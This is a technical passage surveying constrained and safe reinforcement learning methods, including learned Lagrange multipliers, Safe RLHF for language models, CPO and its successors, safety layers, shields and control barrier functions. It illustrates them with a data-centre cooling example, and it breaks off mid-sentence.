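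A controller tuned for one reward scale can fail on another, because multiplying all rewards by ten also multiplies the correct $\lambda$ by ten. Stooke and colleagues fix this by rescaling the cost's influence on each update to match the reward's. On one task, learning then looked nearly the same whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10. They also divide the objective by $1 + \lambda$, so that a large $\lambda$ doesn't cause a huge policy update.

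Later comparisons are less favourable to PID control. Sootla and colleagues found no significant difference between PID and plain multipliers, even after considerable tuning. On a simulated driving task, the PID version had a lower average cost during training (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th percentile (83 against 64). None of the multiplier methods converged on another task, Reacher.

In the tests by Belouadah and colleagues, the PID method got back to its limit faster than PPO-Lag on seven of nine tasks. But its return fell sharply on some of them, including the PointGoal navigation task, where it earned 6.4 and PPO-Lag earned 21.8. Poorly chosen PID gains could explain that result. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) call multiplier methods, including the PID version, very sensitive to their parameters in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement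 Learning*.

### Adjusting the correction to the slope

A fixed gain does not adapt to how strongly the policy's parameters affect the cost. A strong correction will overshoot if a small change in the parameters changes the cost a lot, and a weak one takes too long if the cost barely responds. Belouadah and colleagues' algorithm, CSPO, measures this sensitivity and adjusts the correction to it.

Let $g$ be the excess over the limit and $\|\nabla g\|$ the steepness of its slope. If the cost were a straight-line function of the parameters, the nearest set of parameters that meets the limit would be $g/\|\nabla g\|$ away. CSPO updates $\lambda$ in the plain way but uses a larger value when it improves the policy:

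$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\, g)}{\|\nabla g\|^2}$$

The constant $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the violation that the correction is meant to remove. Suppose the plant uses B on 70% of days and the limit is 40%. The excess is 3 minutes and the slope is 10, so $p$ is 0.3 above its limit. The extra weight is $0.03\alpha$. Multiplying it by the slope gives a pull on $p$ of $0.3\alpha$, which is a fraction $\alpha$ of that distance.

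The extra term acts much like proportional control, with a gain that depends on the slope, but it applies only above the limit, so it can't act before a violation occurs. Its absence below the limit also has an advantage, as Belouadah and colleagues prove that CSPO leaves the solutions of the original problem unchanged, in the sense that the same policies satisfy the first-order conditions for an optimum.

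CSPO was tested on nine simulated tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five training runs per task. Its average cost late in training was within the limit on all nine, while PPO-Lag exceeded the limit on four. CSPO also earned more reward than PPO-Lag on eight tasks. The largest gap was on Hopper, a one-legged robot, where CSPO earned 1,692 and PPO-Lag earned 607. Several of the other gaps are smaller than the uncertainty in the results. On HalfCheetah, the PID method stayed within the limit and earned 2,798, compared with 2,008 for CSPO.

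When training went over the limit, CSPO took an average of 2 to 8 epochs to get back within it, depending on the task, compared with 5 to 26 for PPO-Lag (an epoch is 20,000 simulation steps). APPO, which adds a quadratic penalty to the multiplier, recovered faster than CSPO on three tasks. CSPO still went over the limit often, averaging between 13 and 123 violations during training, depending on the task. On PointButton it had more violations than PPO-Lag (104 against 83).

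CSPO was less sensitive than PPO-Lag to the starting $\lambda$. Values from 0.001 to 0.05 gave similar results, although 0.1 left part of the cost allowance unused. However, CSPO has its own parameter to tune, $\alpha$. The main results use 0.85 for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation, and a rule that sets $\alpha$ automatically did not consistently raise the return. Belouadah and colleagues warn that noisy estimates of the cost's slope can weaken the method when costs are rare or change abruptly.

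Once the policy has met its limit, the multiplier falls, and the pursuit of reward can also push the policy back over the limit. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) adds a second constraint during training to address this. When a learned cost estimate predicts a violation, the algorithm samples small changes to the proposed action and trains the policy towards a nearby action with a lower predicted cost. This constraint has its own multiplier, so the guidance can return quickly if the policy drifts back over the limit. The paper reports fewer violations and smaller oscillations in simulation.

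*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) extends the use of control theory with a method that estimates the disturbance learning causes to the cost and compensates for it. The plain and PID multipliers are formally special cases of this method, which has so far been tested only in simulation.

### Language models

The same loop can train a chatbot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. A single preference mixes helpfulness with safety, so a refusal to explain how to commit a crime may win or lose depending on which the person values more. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separates the two by having annotators judge which answer is more helpful and, independently, which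 is more harmful. The annotators also marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.

The helpfulness judgements train a reward model $R$, and the harm judgements train a cost model $C$. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the predicted probability that the answer is harmful is $1/(1 + e^{-C(x,y)})$. A cost of 0 means a 50% probability of harm, and a cost of $-3$ means about 5%.

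Dai and colleagues first write the constraint as $C(x,y) \le 0$ for every prompt and every answer. They consider this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limit the average instead:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\,[C(x,y)] \le d$$

The limit $d$ was 0 in the first round of training and $-3$ in the next two. This is a weaker requirement than the plant's average limit, because costs can be negative here, whereas a cool minute in the server hall can only count as zero. Very safe answers can therefore offset a harmful one. If nine answers in ten have a cost of $-5$ and the tenth has a cost of 15, the average is $-3$, although the tenth is almost certainly harmful.

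The multiplier update also differs slightly. It changes the logarithm of $\lambda$, which keeps $\lambda$ positive without a floor, and uses a moving average of recent costs. The averaging smooths the noise but adds some delay.

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a small research model. On their own test prompts, the share of answers that annotators marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also compared the models' answers, and the new model's Elo rating, which is calculated from pairwise wins, was 364 points higher for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness.

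These gains can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because each round also brought new human judgements, and the later rounds added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. A more direct test, judged by GPT-4, compared the learned multiplier with seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. The very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the learned multiplier. Annotators also agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69% and 67%) than when they gave a single overall preference (62%).

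*Safe RLHF* has since become a reference point. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the *Safe RLHF* objective as standard and uses its reward model for tests. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the original method gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet the constraint. It replaces the limit on the average with one that should hold with high confidence.

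Among the successors, *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the largest theoretical advance. It treats a conversation as a continuing CMDP, whereas *Safe RLHF* covers only single exchanges, and its two algorithms need no separate reward model. The paper proves that they converge to the global optimum, with an error that shrinks at a polynomial rate as the number of policy updates, the length of the sampled conversations and the number of human comparisons grow. This proof doesn't show that a chatbot trained this way gives fewer harmful answers.

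A convergence guarantee also does not solve the oscillation problem if it covers only the average model from a training run. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) notes that such a guarantee is often insufficient because developers deploy the last model, and the paper modifies the updates to stabilise that model. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the safety requirement to training itself. Some methods collect feedback on answers from slightly altered models, and this paper proves that, with high probability, the altered models in its method also meet every limit.

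Other successors change or drop the learned multiplier. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) keeps the multiplier but criticises the memory and computation needed to train three models. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates its answer.

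None of this shows that any laboratory trains a deployed model with a learned multiplier. Dai and colleagues cite no laboratory that does, and they say the approach behind Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, needs people to adjust the weights by hand. They were writing in 2023, and laboratories may work differently now.

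## How can each policy update be kept within the limit?

A learned multiplier responds to violations that have already happened, so training passes through policies that break the limit. Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every policy during training within the limit, or close to it. Before each update, CPO predicts how the cost will change and selects only from updates that should leave it within the limit.

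Ideally, each update would choose the policy with the highest return among those that are close to the current policy, $\pi_k$, and have an expected cost of at most $d$. But a new policy's cost can't be measured before the policy runs, so CPO has to estimate it from data collected under $\pi_k$. It also needs a bound on how wrong the estimate can be.

### Predicting the cost of an untried policy

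The estimate uses the cost advantage, $A_C^{\pi}(s,a)$. This is the extra cost to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ from the start. If turning down the chillers at noon adds 3 discounted hot minutes compared with what the current policy would do, the advantage of that action is 3. The difference in cost between a new policy $\pi'$ and the old one is exactly

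$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\bigl[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\bigr]$$

Here $d^{\pi'}$ is the distribution of states that the new policy visits, with later visits discounted. The program has no samples from it, so CPO uses the states that the old policy visited, $d^{\pi}$. The resulting estimate, the surrogate, is accurate for very small changes of policy but can fail when the new policy leads the system to different states. If the old policy rarely let the hall get warm, the surrogate gives little weight to warm states, even if the hall would be warm every afternoon under the new policy.

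Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on this error:

$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\bigl[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\bigr] + \frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\bigl[D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\bigr]$$

The first term on the right is the surrogate, and the second bounds its error. $D_{TV}$ measures how much the two policies differ in a state, from 0 (the same action probabilities) to 1 (no actions in common). $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the average advantage of the new policy's actions. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the error term comes from adding up cost over time. The other arises because a different action now can change the states the system visits for a long time afterwards.

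### The theorem and its allowance

One way to use this bound is to add the error term to the constraint, so that the program accepts a new policy only if its worst-case cost is within $d$. Achiam and colleagues prove that if the first policy is feasible, this update always has a solution, every later policy is feasible, and the return never falls. But when $\gamma$ is close to 1, the error term is so large that the steps may be tiny.

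CPO leaves the error term out and limits the size of the step instead:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\bigl[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\bigl[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\bigr] \le d, \qquad \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k) \le \delta$$

$A^{\pi_k}$ is the advantage for reward. $\bar{D}_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how much two policies differ, averaged over the states the old policy visited. The policies within $\delta$ of the old one form the trust region. An earlier algorithm, TRPO, used such a region but had no cost constraint.

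Without the error term, a new policy can exceed the limit. The paper's Proposition 2 states by how much:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the square root is 0.141. Dividing by $(1-\gamma)^2$ multiplies it by 10,000, so the allowance above $d$ is about 1,400. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$ even if the hall is hot every minute, so the theorem doesn't rule out any possible level of cost.

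An allowance of 1 would require a $\delta$ of about $5\times10^{-9}$, two million times smaller than 0.01. Step length is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\delta}$, so training would need about 1,400 times as many steps to cover the same distance. The paper's experiments used $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.995$, which give an allowance of about 5,600 for $\epsilon = 1$, while their cost limits were between 0.1 and 10.

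The calculation makes the bound look somewhat looser than it is, because $\epsilon$ isn't a constant. If the new policy behaves almost like the old one in every state, $\epsilon$ is close to zero and the bound is tighter. But the trust region restricts only the average change over the states the old policy visited. A large change in one rarely visited state can keep $\epsilon$ high, and the program has no practical way to check every state. The theorem shows that the possible overshoot shrinks as the step gets smaller, but it gives an operator no useful figure for a step of practical size.

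### What the program computes

Even the version without the error term is too expensive to solve exactly for a neural network. CPO replaces the return and the cost with straight lines and the KL divergence with a quadratic. Write $\theta$ for the network's parameters, $g$ for the slope of the return, $b$ for the slope of the cost, $c = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ for the current excess, and $H$ for the matrix that describes the curvature of the divergence. The problem is now

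$$\max_\theta\; g^T(\theta-\theta_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^T(\theta-\theta_k) \le 0, \qquad \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_k)^T H(\theta-\theta_k) \le \delta$$

A formula gives the solution when there is only one cost limit. When there are several, CPO solves a small problem with one unknown for each limit and one for the trust region. These unknowns are Lagrange multipliers, but CPO computes them from scratch at every update, so they cannot lag behind the policy.

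In the cooling plant example, $p$ is again the share of days on which the plant uses setting B, so the plant has $10p$ hot minutes a day against a limit of 4. The curvature of the divergence is $1/(p(1-p))$. At $p = 0.3$ with $\delta = 0.01$, the trust region allows a move of 0.065, so the first update raises $p$ to 0.365. The trust region would let the second update go past 0.4, but the limit on hot minutes stops it there. CPO therefore reaches 0.4 in two updates and stays there, whereas the plain multiplier made $p$ swing around that value.

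If the plant starts at $p = 0.7$, no policy in the trust region meets the limit. CPO then uses a recovery step, which ignores the reward and moves as far as the trust region allows in the direction that lowers cost fastest:

$$\theta = \theta_k - \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^T H^{-1} b}}\; H^{-1} b$$

| Policy | $p$ | Hot minutes a day | Next update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 7.0 | recovery |
| 2 | 0.64 | 6.4 | recovery |
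| 3 | 0.57 | 5.7 | recovery |
| 4 | 0.50 | 5.0 | recovery |
| 5 | 0.43 | 4.3 | normal |
| 6 | 0.40 | 4.0 | stays at the limit |

This example makes CPO look better than it is, because the plant's cost is exactly linear in $p$, one day's choice doesn't affect the next day's conditions, and I have assumed perfect measurements.

 

Measurement error alone can push the plant over its limit. If the plant records an average of 3 hot minutes a day at $p = 0.4$ but the true average is 4, the next update raises $p$ to 0.47, which raises the true average to 4.7.

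CPO has two safeguards against such errors. The first is a line search, which checks the proposed step against sampled estimates of the surrogate cost and the divergence, and shortens the step until it passes. This catches errors from the straight-line approximation, but not those from noisy data or unfamiliar states, because the check reuses the old policy's data.

The second safeguard is a margin, which Achiam and colleagues create by cost shaping. They increase the true cost by a learned model's estimate of the probability that the system will enter an unsafe state within a set number of steps. A cool minute with a 30% chance of overheating soon after would then cost 0.3 instead of 0. Because the extra cost is never negative, keeping the shaped total within $d$ also keeps the true total within it. The shaped cost also rises before a violation, which gives the program a smoother signal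 to learn from.

### CPO in simulation

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on three simulated robots: a point that moves in a plane, a four-legged ant and a simple humanoid. All three did the Circle task described earlier, where each step outside the safe zone added a cost of 1. For the point, the circle was 30 units across and the safe zone was 5. The point and the ant also did a Gather task, which rewarded them for collecting apples and added a cost of 1 for each bomb. The point was allowed an expected discounted cost of 0.1, roughly one bomb in ten runs.

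The results are averages over 5 random seeds for the point and 10 for the other robots. CPO held the cost almost exactly at its limit in both point tasks and approximately at its limit in the other three. TRPO, which ignored the constraint, exceeded the limit in every task, so the limits did restrict what the robots could do.

Achiam and colleagues mainly compared CPO with a plain learned multiplier that used the same trust region and line search. The multiplier method usually met the limit by the end, but it often over- or under-corrected on the way. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 instead of 0 kept the point robot within its limit but could greatly reduce its reward. They tried two step sizes for the multiplier and reported the better one. The PID version came three years later, so these results compare CPO only with the simplest form of the multiplier method.

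Most of the cost curves show the shaped cost, since the algorithms were constraining that cost. Only the curves for the point's Gather task, which used no shaping, show the true cost. When the shaped cost is at the limit, the true cost is at or below it, which is good for CPO. But this also means that some of the multiplier method's apparent violations may not have broken the limit on the true cost. In a separate comparison that plots the true cost, CPO's approximation errors almost disappeared with shaping, and CPO came close to meeting the limit without it.

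Each update in the experiments used 50,000 or 100,000 steps of data. At one step a minute, the cooling plant would take 35 to 69 days to collect that much, and a policy over the limit would stay in service all that time. CPO also needed some tuning on the ant and the humanoid. With one setting for estimating the cost advantages, it greatly overestimated the slope of the cost and took unsafe steps. Achiam and colleagues tried three values to find a better one, which is harmless in a simulator but not on a plant.

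### Projecting after the reward step

CPO needs a separate recovery step because its combined problem may have no solution after a violation. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) avoid this in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* by splitting the update in two. Their algorithm, PCPO, first takes an ordinary trust-region step towards more reward, ignoring the limit. It then moves to the nearest policy that meets a linear approximation of the limit, measuring distance by either KL divergence or the Euclidean distance between parameters. If there are several limits, it projects onto each in turn.

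For the plant at $p = 0.7$, PCPO's reward step would raise $p$ to 0.765, and its projection would lower it to 0.4 in the same update. CPO needed five updates to reach 0.4. PCPO is faster because the trust region limits only its reward step.

For projection by KL divergence, Yang and colleagues prove the same worst-case bound as CPO's when the current policy is feasible, so the allowance of 1,400 applies here too. When the current policy is over the limit, the bound is looser. Write $c^+$ for the excess. The $\delta$ in the bound then becomes

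$$\delta + \frac{(c^+)^2}{2\,b^T H^{-1} b}$$

The added term measures the distance to the limit. For the plant at $p = 0.7$, it raises 0.01 to 0.224, which multiplies the allowance by 4.7 for the same $\epsilon$.

Yang and colleagues argue that the straight-line limit is accurate enough if $\delta$ is small, but after a violation the length of the projection also depends on the excess. Belouadah and colleagues note that the error of a linearised cost grows with the square of the step. The plant's move of 0.3 is 4.6 times as long as the trust region allows at that point, so for a curved cost the error could be about 21 times as large as at the region's edge. The printed projection problem also lacks the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ on the cost advantage. *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022) includes it when it restates the method. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a program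 without that factor would underestimate every change in cost by a factor of 100.

Yang and colleagues report an average of 3.5 times less constraint violation and about 15% more reward than the best existing methods in four simulated tasks, two with robots and two with traffic. In *Embedding Safety into RL*, however, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024) say that projection improves stability but makes it harder to maximise reward.

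*Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) presents a newer projection method that doesn't need a formula for the slope of the cost. It tries small changes to the network's weights and uses the steepest change in cost between any two of them to judge which updates are safe. The method assumes that the current weights are feasible, that the cost changes smoothly nearby, and that the program can evaluate the cost of any weights it tries. On a live plant, evaluating the cost requires either a trustworthy model or testing each candidate on the plant itself. The learned policy starts out as a correction to a backup controller, which makes it more plausible that the initial weights are feasible.

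### Trust regions that contain only safe policies

In the plant's first update from $p = 0.3$, the limit had no influence because the whole trust region was feasible. Milosevic and colleagues give two reasons why CPO tends to oscillate around its limit and overshoot it in practice. The first is that, as in this update, the constraint has no effect until the policy is close to the boundary. The second is noise in the estimated cost advantages.

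Their method, C-TRPO, changes how the trust region measures distance. It adds a term that grows without bound as a policy's cost approaches the limit, so every policy at a finite distance is safe. With a logarithmic term of weight 1, the plant's first step from $p = 0.3$ would shrink from 0.065 to about 0.014, and later steps would get even shorter as $p$ approached 0.4.

If the program could solve this problem exactly and started with a safe policy, it would never violate the limit. But the new distance depends on the expected costs of both the current policy and the candidate. The program can only estimate the current policy's cost, and it hasn't run the candidate. The practical version therefore approximates the distance with a surrogate and still needs a recovery step. Milosevic and colleagues report that, in simulation, it produced smaller violations than common alternatives, with competitive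 returns.

### Moving gradually towards the limit

Other recent methods don't try to reach the feasible set in one update. In *SB-TRPO*, Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2025) combine the reward and cost directions so that each step is meant to achieve a fixed fraction of the best available cost reduction, and the rest of the step can go towards improving reward. They developed the method for tasks with a cost limit of zero.

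Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026), in *SafeMPO*, also improve safety gradually. Their method first solves a surrogate problem without the restrictions of a neural network, and the solution is guaranteed to move closer to the feasible set. A network then learns to imitate that solution. They argue that this makes training more stable early on, when the policy has little information about where the limits are. In their tests, even the simplest algorithm of this kind matched or beat highly tuned rivals.

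The theorem for SafeMPO guarantees convergence to the safe set if each increment brings the policy closer to it. This guarantee is weaker than that of CPO's ideal update, because policies can be over the limit on the way. Suppose each update halves the plant's excess, starting with B every day. The plant would then have 10, 7, 5.5, 4.75 and 4.4 hot minutes a day, and would converge to 4 without reaching it. The imitation step can also introduce error, because a network that copies the safer solution badly may not be any safer.

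### Improving reward and risk in the same step

Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, replace the cost limit with a learned measure of risk between 0 and 1. The risk is zero only if the policy will never violate a constraint from the current state. In its simplest form, it equals $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation 10 steps away gives a risk of 0.90, and one 100 steps away gives 0.37. The version they use also accounts for how severe a violation is.

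At each update, Hao and colleagues' algorithm, CCPO, calculates the direction that raises the return fastest and the direction that lowers risk fastest. If the two are more than 90 degrees apart, it removes from each the part that opposes the other. Any sum of the resulting directions with positive weights improves both objectives if the step is short enough. The authors call the set of these sums the safety cone. With the weights they choose, the final direction lies exactly halfway between the original two.

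They prove that a step in this direction raises the return and lowers the risk at the same time. The proof assumes exact slopes for both objectives, directions that aren't exactly opposite, and a limit on how quickly each slope changes. If the slopes change at rates of at most $L_{\text{task}}$ and $L_{\text{risk}}$, any step size below both $1/(2L_{\text{task}})$ and $1/(2L_{\text{risk}})$ is small enough.

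A second theorem guarantees that the risk comes within a chosen tolerance of its minimum after a finite number of updates and then stays there. Within that region, the policy later reaches a point where no small change can improve the return much without raising the risk. The theorem also assumes that the slope of the risk is never small while the risk is still well above its minimum. Otherwise the program could get stuck on a plateau. Hao and colleagues cite a result that supports this assumption for small problems with a table of states and actions, but there is no simple way to read off the constants in the bound for a neural network. The practical algorithm also estimates both slopes from samples.

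Neither theorem includes a limit $d$. At the plant, raising $p$ increases both reward and risk, so the direction that improves reward is exactly opposite to the one that reduces risk. CCPO then follows the risk direction alone and moves towards using setting A every day. That would save 8%, although the plant's limit of 4 hot minutes allows a saving of 10.4%. If even the safest policy carries some risk, getting close to the minimum risk doesn't ensure that the plant meets any particular limit.

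In a simulated braking task, a car approached an obstacle from 15 different starting states. CCPO stopped in time from all of them, at an average cost 1.05% above the optimum. CPO also stopped in time, but at an average cost 39.44% above it. Three other methods, including PPO-Lag, failed from at least one starting state. Hao and colleagues also ran four navigation tasks with five seeds each, and measured violations and return over the last tenth of training:

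| Task | Episode violation rate, CCPO | Episode violation rate, CPO | Return, CCPO | Return, CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 4.91% | 50.17% | 23.72 | 22.37 |
| CarGoal | 0.48% | 46.89% | 28.61 | 12.68 |
| DoggoGoal | 0.30% | 4.79% | 25.06 | 25.67 |
| RacecarGoal | 4.49% | 26.12% | 13.86 | 17.70 |

CCPO had far fewer violations than CPO on every task, and on CarGoal it also earned more than twice the return. But the two algorithms have different goals. CPO is allowed to incur average cost up to its limit, while CCPO has no such allowance and keeps reducing risk whenever reward and risk conflict.

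## How are unsafe actions blocked before they are carried out?

All the methods so far change the policy between updates, using costs averaged over many steps. That suits a limit on an average, but it can miss rare violations of a per-step constraint. Suppose the cooling plant's policy lets the hall overheat in one minute out of 100,000, at random, or about five minutes a year. A batch of 50,000 steps, a size that CPO's experiments used, would contain no hot minute about 60% of the time, leaving the program with no sign of the problem.

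A safety filter checks each action just before the system carries it out. It evaluates only one action in one state, so it works the same way for an untrained policy as for a trained one. But it needs a way to predict the action's effects. The main designs differ in where that prediction comes from and how far ahead it extends.

### Correcting an action with a linear model

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, wanted to train policies on physical systems such as data-centre cooling units without a single violation. Their filter, the safety layer, predicts one step ahead. Write $\bar c(s)$ for the monitored quantity, here the hall's temperature, and $C$ for its upper limit. A small neural network reads the state and outputs a vector $g(s)$, which gives the predicted next value:

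$$\bar c(s') \approx \bar c(s) + g(s)^T a$$

The network can depend on the state in a complicated way, but the prediction is a straight line in the action. That makes it easy to find the permitted action nearest to the proposed one, $a_\pi$:

$$a^* = a_\pi - \lambda\, g(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\bar c(s) + g(s)^T a_\pi - C}{g(s)^T g(s)}\right)$$

This $\lambda$ is also a Lagrange multiplier, but the layer computes a new one for every action.

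Suppose the hall is at 26.5 degrees, the limit is 27, and each action cuts chiller output and fan speed by some percentage from the levels that hold the temperature steady. Each per cent off the chillers warms the hall by 0.04 degrees over the next minute, and each per cent off the fans warms it by 0.03. The policy proposes cuts of 20% and 10%, which would warm the hall by a predicted 1.1 degrees, to 27.6. This is 0.6 degrees over the limit, so $\lambda$ is $0.6/0.0025 = 240$. The layer reduces the cuts by 9.6 and 7.2 percentage points, to 10.4% and 2.8%, which brings the predicted temperature to exactly 27. The corrected action is the nearest one in percentage points that meets the limit, but it may not be the one that saves the most electricity.

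To build the model, engineers need records of single steps, each with a state, an action and the state that followed. They can use old logs without knowing which policy or operator chose the actions. But the formula guarantees only that the prediction meets the limit. If the real hall is 25% more sensitive than the model, the corrected action warms it by 0.625 degrees and breaks the limit.

Dalal and colleagues also assume that a permitted action exists and that at most one limit affects the correction at a time. If temperature and humidity are both about to exceed their limits, a correction for one may leave the other above its limit. A standard numerical solver can handle several limits at once, but it needs more computation.

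The formula also does not account for how far the equipment can be adjusted. If a surge in load takes the hall to 27.9 degrees, the layer computes an increase of 14.4% in chiller output and 10.8% in fan speed. With only 10% of chiller output in reserve, the hall would still be at about 27.2 degrees a minute later. Dalal and colleagues note that real installations have a conservative backup controller for such moments, and that running costs are lower when this less efficient controller takes over less often.

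Inertia is another problem for a one-step prediction, because a vehicle heading fast for a wall can't stop in one step. The layer has to intervene early, so Dalal and colleagues set its limit some distance inside the true one. In one of their tasks, a simulated spaceship flies down a corridor 1 unit wide, and the layer begins to correct it 0.05 units from each wall. The designer has to choose this margin, and the method doesn't include a proof that it is wide enough.

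The margins were wide enough in all four simulated tasks, two with a ball and two with a spaceship. With the layer, there were no violations in any of the ten training runs per task. Penalising the program for approaching the boundary left a substantial number of violations at all six margins tried. But the layer's count of zero excludes the 1,000 episodes per task that supplied data for the model, in which the program acted at random until time ran out or it crossed a limit.

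Logs from a working plant would avoid that danger, but the model may learn less from them. When Dalal and colleagues collected data by holding one random action fixed through each episode, the model fitted its data better but the safety layer worked worse. Operators who leave the chillers at one setting all day produce similar data.

### Shields computed from a specification

Some actions look harmless one step ahead but make a violation unavoidable later. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). The tank holds 100 litres and must neither run dry nor overflow. Up to 1 litre flows out each second. An open inlet valve adds between 1 and 2 litres a second, and to limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. If the valve opens when the tank holds 97 litres, the tank will hold at most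 99 litres a second later. But the valve must stay open for two more seconds, by which time the tank may have overflowed.

Their solution is a shield, a filter that a program computes before learning starts. Engineers supply a specification and an abstraction. The specification is written in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about sequences of events, such as the three-second rule. The abstraction is a simplified model of the environment with finitely many states. It must cover everything the environment might do, but it doesn't need probabilities.

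The program treats the problem as a game in which the environment tries to force a violation. It first removes every state that breaks the specification. It then removes every state from which the environment could force the system into a removed one, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. The remaining states form the winning region. During operation, the shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the system in that region.

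For the tank, the shield blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres a second could raise it from 94 litres to the forbidden 100. It also stops an open valve from closing until the tank holds at least 4 litres. The game has 602 states, and the program computed the shield in less than a second.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, if the abstraction is correct, the shield always leaves at least one action available and never allows a violation. The shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could then cause a violation, so it interferes as little as possible. If the starting state lies outside the winning region, no shield exists, and the engineers learn this before the system runs.

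The guarantee no longer holds if the abstraction is wrong. The shield can also stop blocking actions, because the game used to build it counts any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the system. For example, if a faulty valve lets in 3 litres a second, which the abstraction excludes, the shield permits every action once it detects the inflow. Engineers would do better to treat that event as an alarm and hand over to the backup controller.

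### Shields for uncertain models

An abstraction without probabilities can be too cautious. If it allows the chillers to fail at any moment, no shield can rule out a violation. Probabilistic shields instead keep the chance of a violation below a threshold, but earlier versions required exact transition probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each probability with an interval estimated from samples and assumes the worst value in that interval.

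This shield keeps a violation budget, which is the probability of a violation that it can still allow. Suppose the plant has a budget of 2%, and the only risk from a thrifty action is that it sometimes leads to a warm state, from which even the safest continuation overheats the hall 15% of the time. If the data show that the chance of reaching the warm state is between 5% and 10%, the worst-case risk is 1.5%, and the shield allows the action. With fewer samples, the range might be 2% to 20%, which raises the worst-case risk to 3%. The shield then allows the action only if it chooses randomly between that action and a safer one. A shield that used a single best estimate of 7% would allow the action outright in both cases, even if the true chance were 20%.

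Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the true probabilities lie within the intervals, every policy that follows the shield meets the safety threshold. Under some further conditions on the abstraction, the best shielded policy also approaches the best safe one as the intervals narrow.

The intervals can be wide, though. If 100 trials of an action never lead to a particular state, a 95% interval for the probability of that transition still extends to 3.6%. For 95% confidence that the intervals for 10,000 transitions all hold at once, this one must extend to about 12%. Sampling alone can't show that a transition is impossible, so the method needs either a list of the possible transitions or a known minimum probability for any that exist. It also used a simulator to sample every action in every state, including dangerous ones, which nobody would do on a live plant.

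The robust shields met the safety threshold in tests on three small simulated environments, each in two versions, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action. Shields based on single estimates often failed to meet it with small and moderate samples. In one version of a Pac-Man game, no robust shield could be built from the smallest samples because the intervals were too wide. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, which is enough to reveal frequent failures but not to confirm that the probability of failure is very low.

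### Control barrier functions

Temperatures and positions vary continuously, so a finite model has to divide them into coarse steps. Control barrier functions work with the continuous equations directly. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, consider systems of the form $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $x$ is the state, $\dot x$ its rate of change and $u$ the action. Engineers choose a smooth function $h$ that is zero or more in safe states and negative elsewhere. It is a control barrier function if, in every state, some available action satisfies

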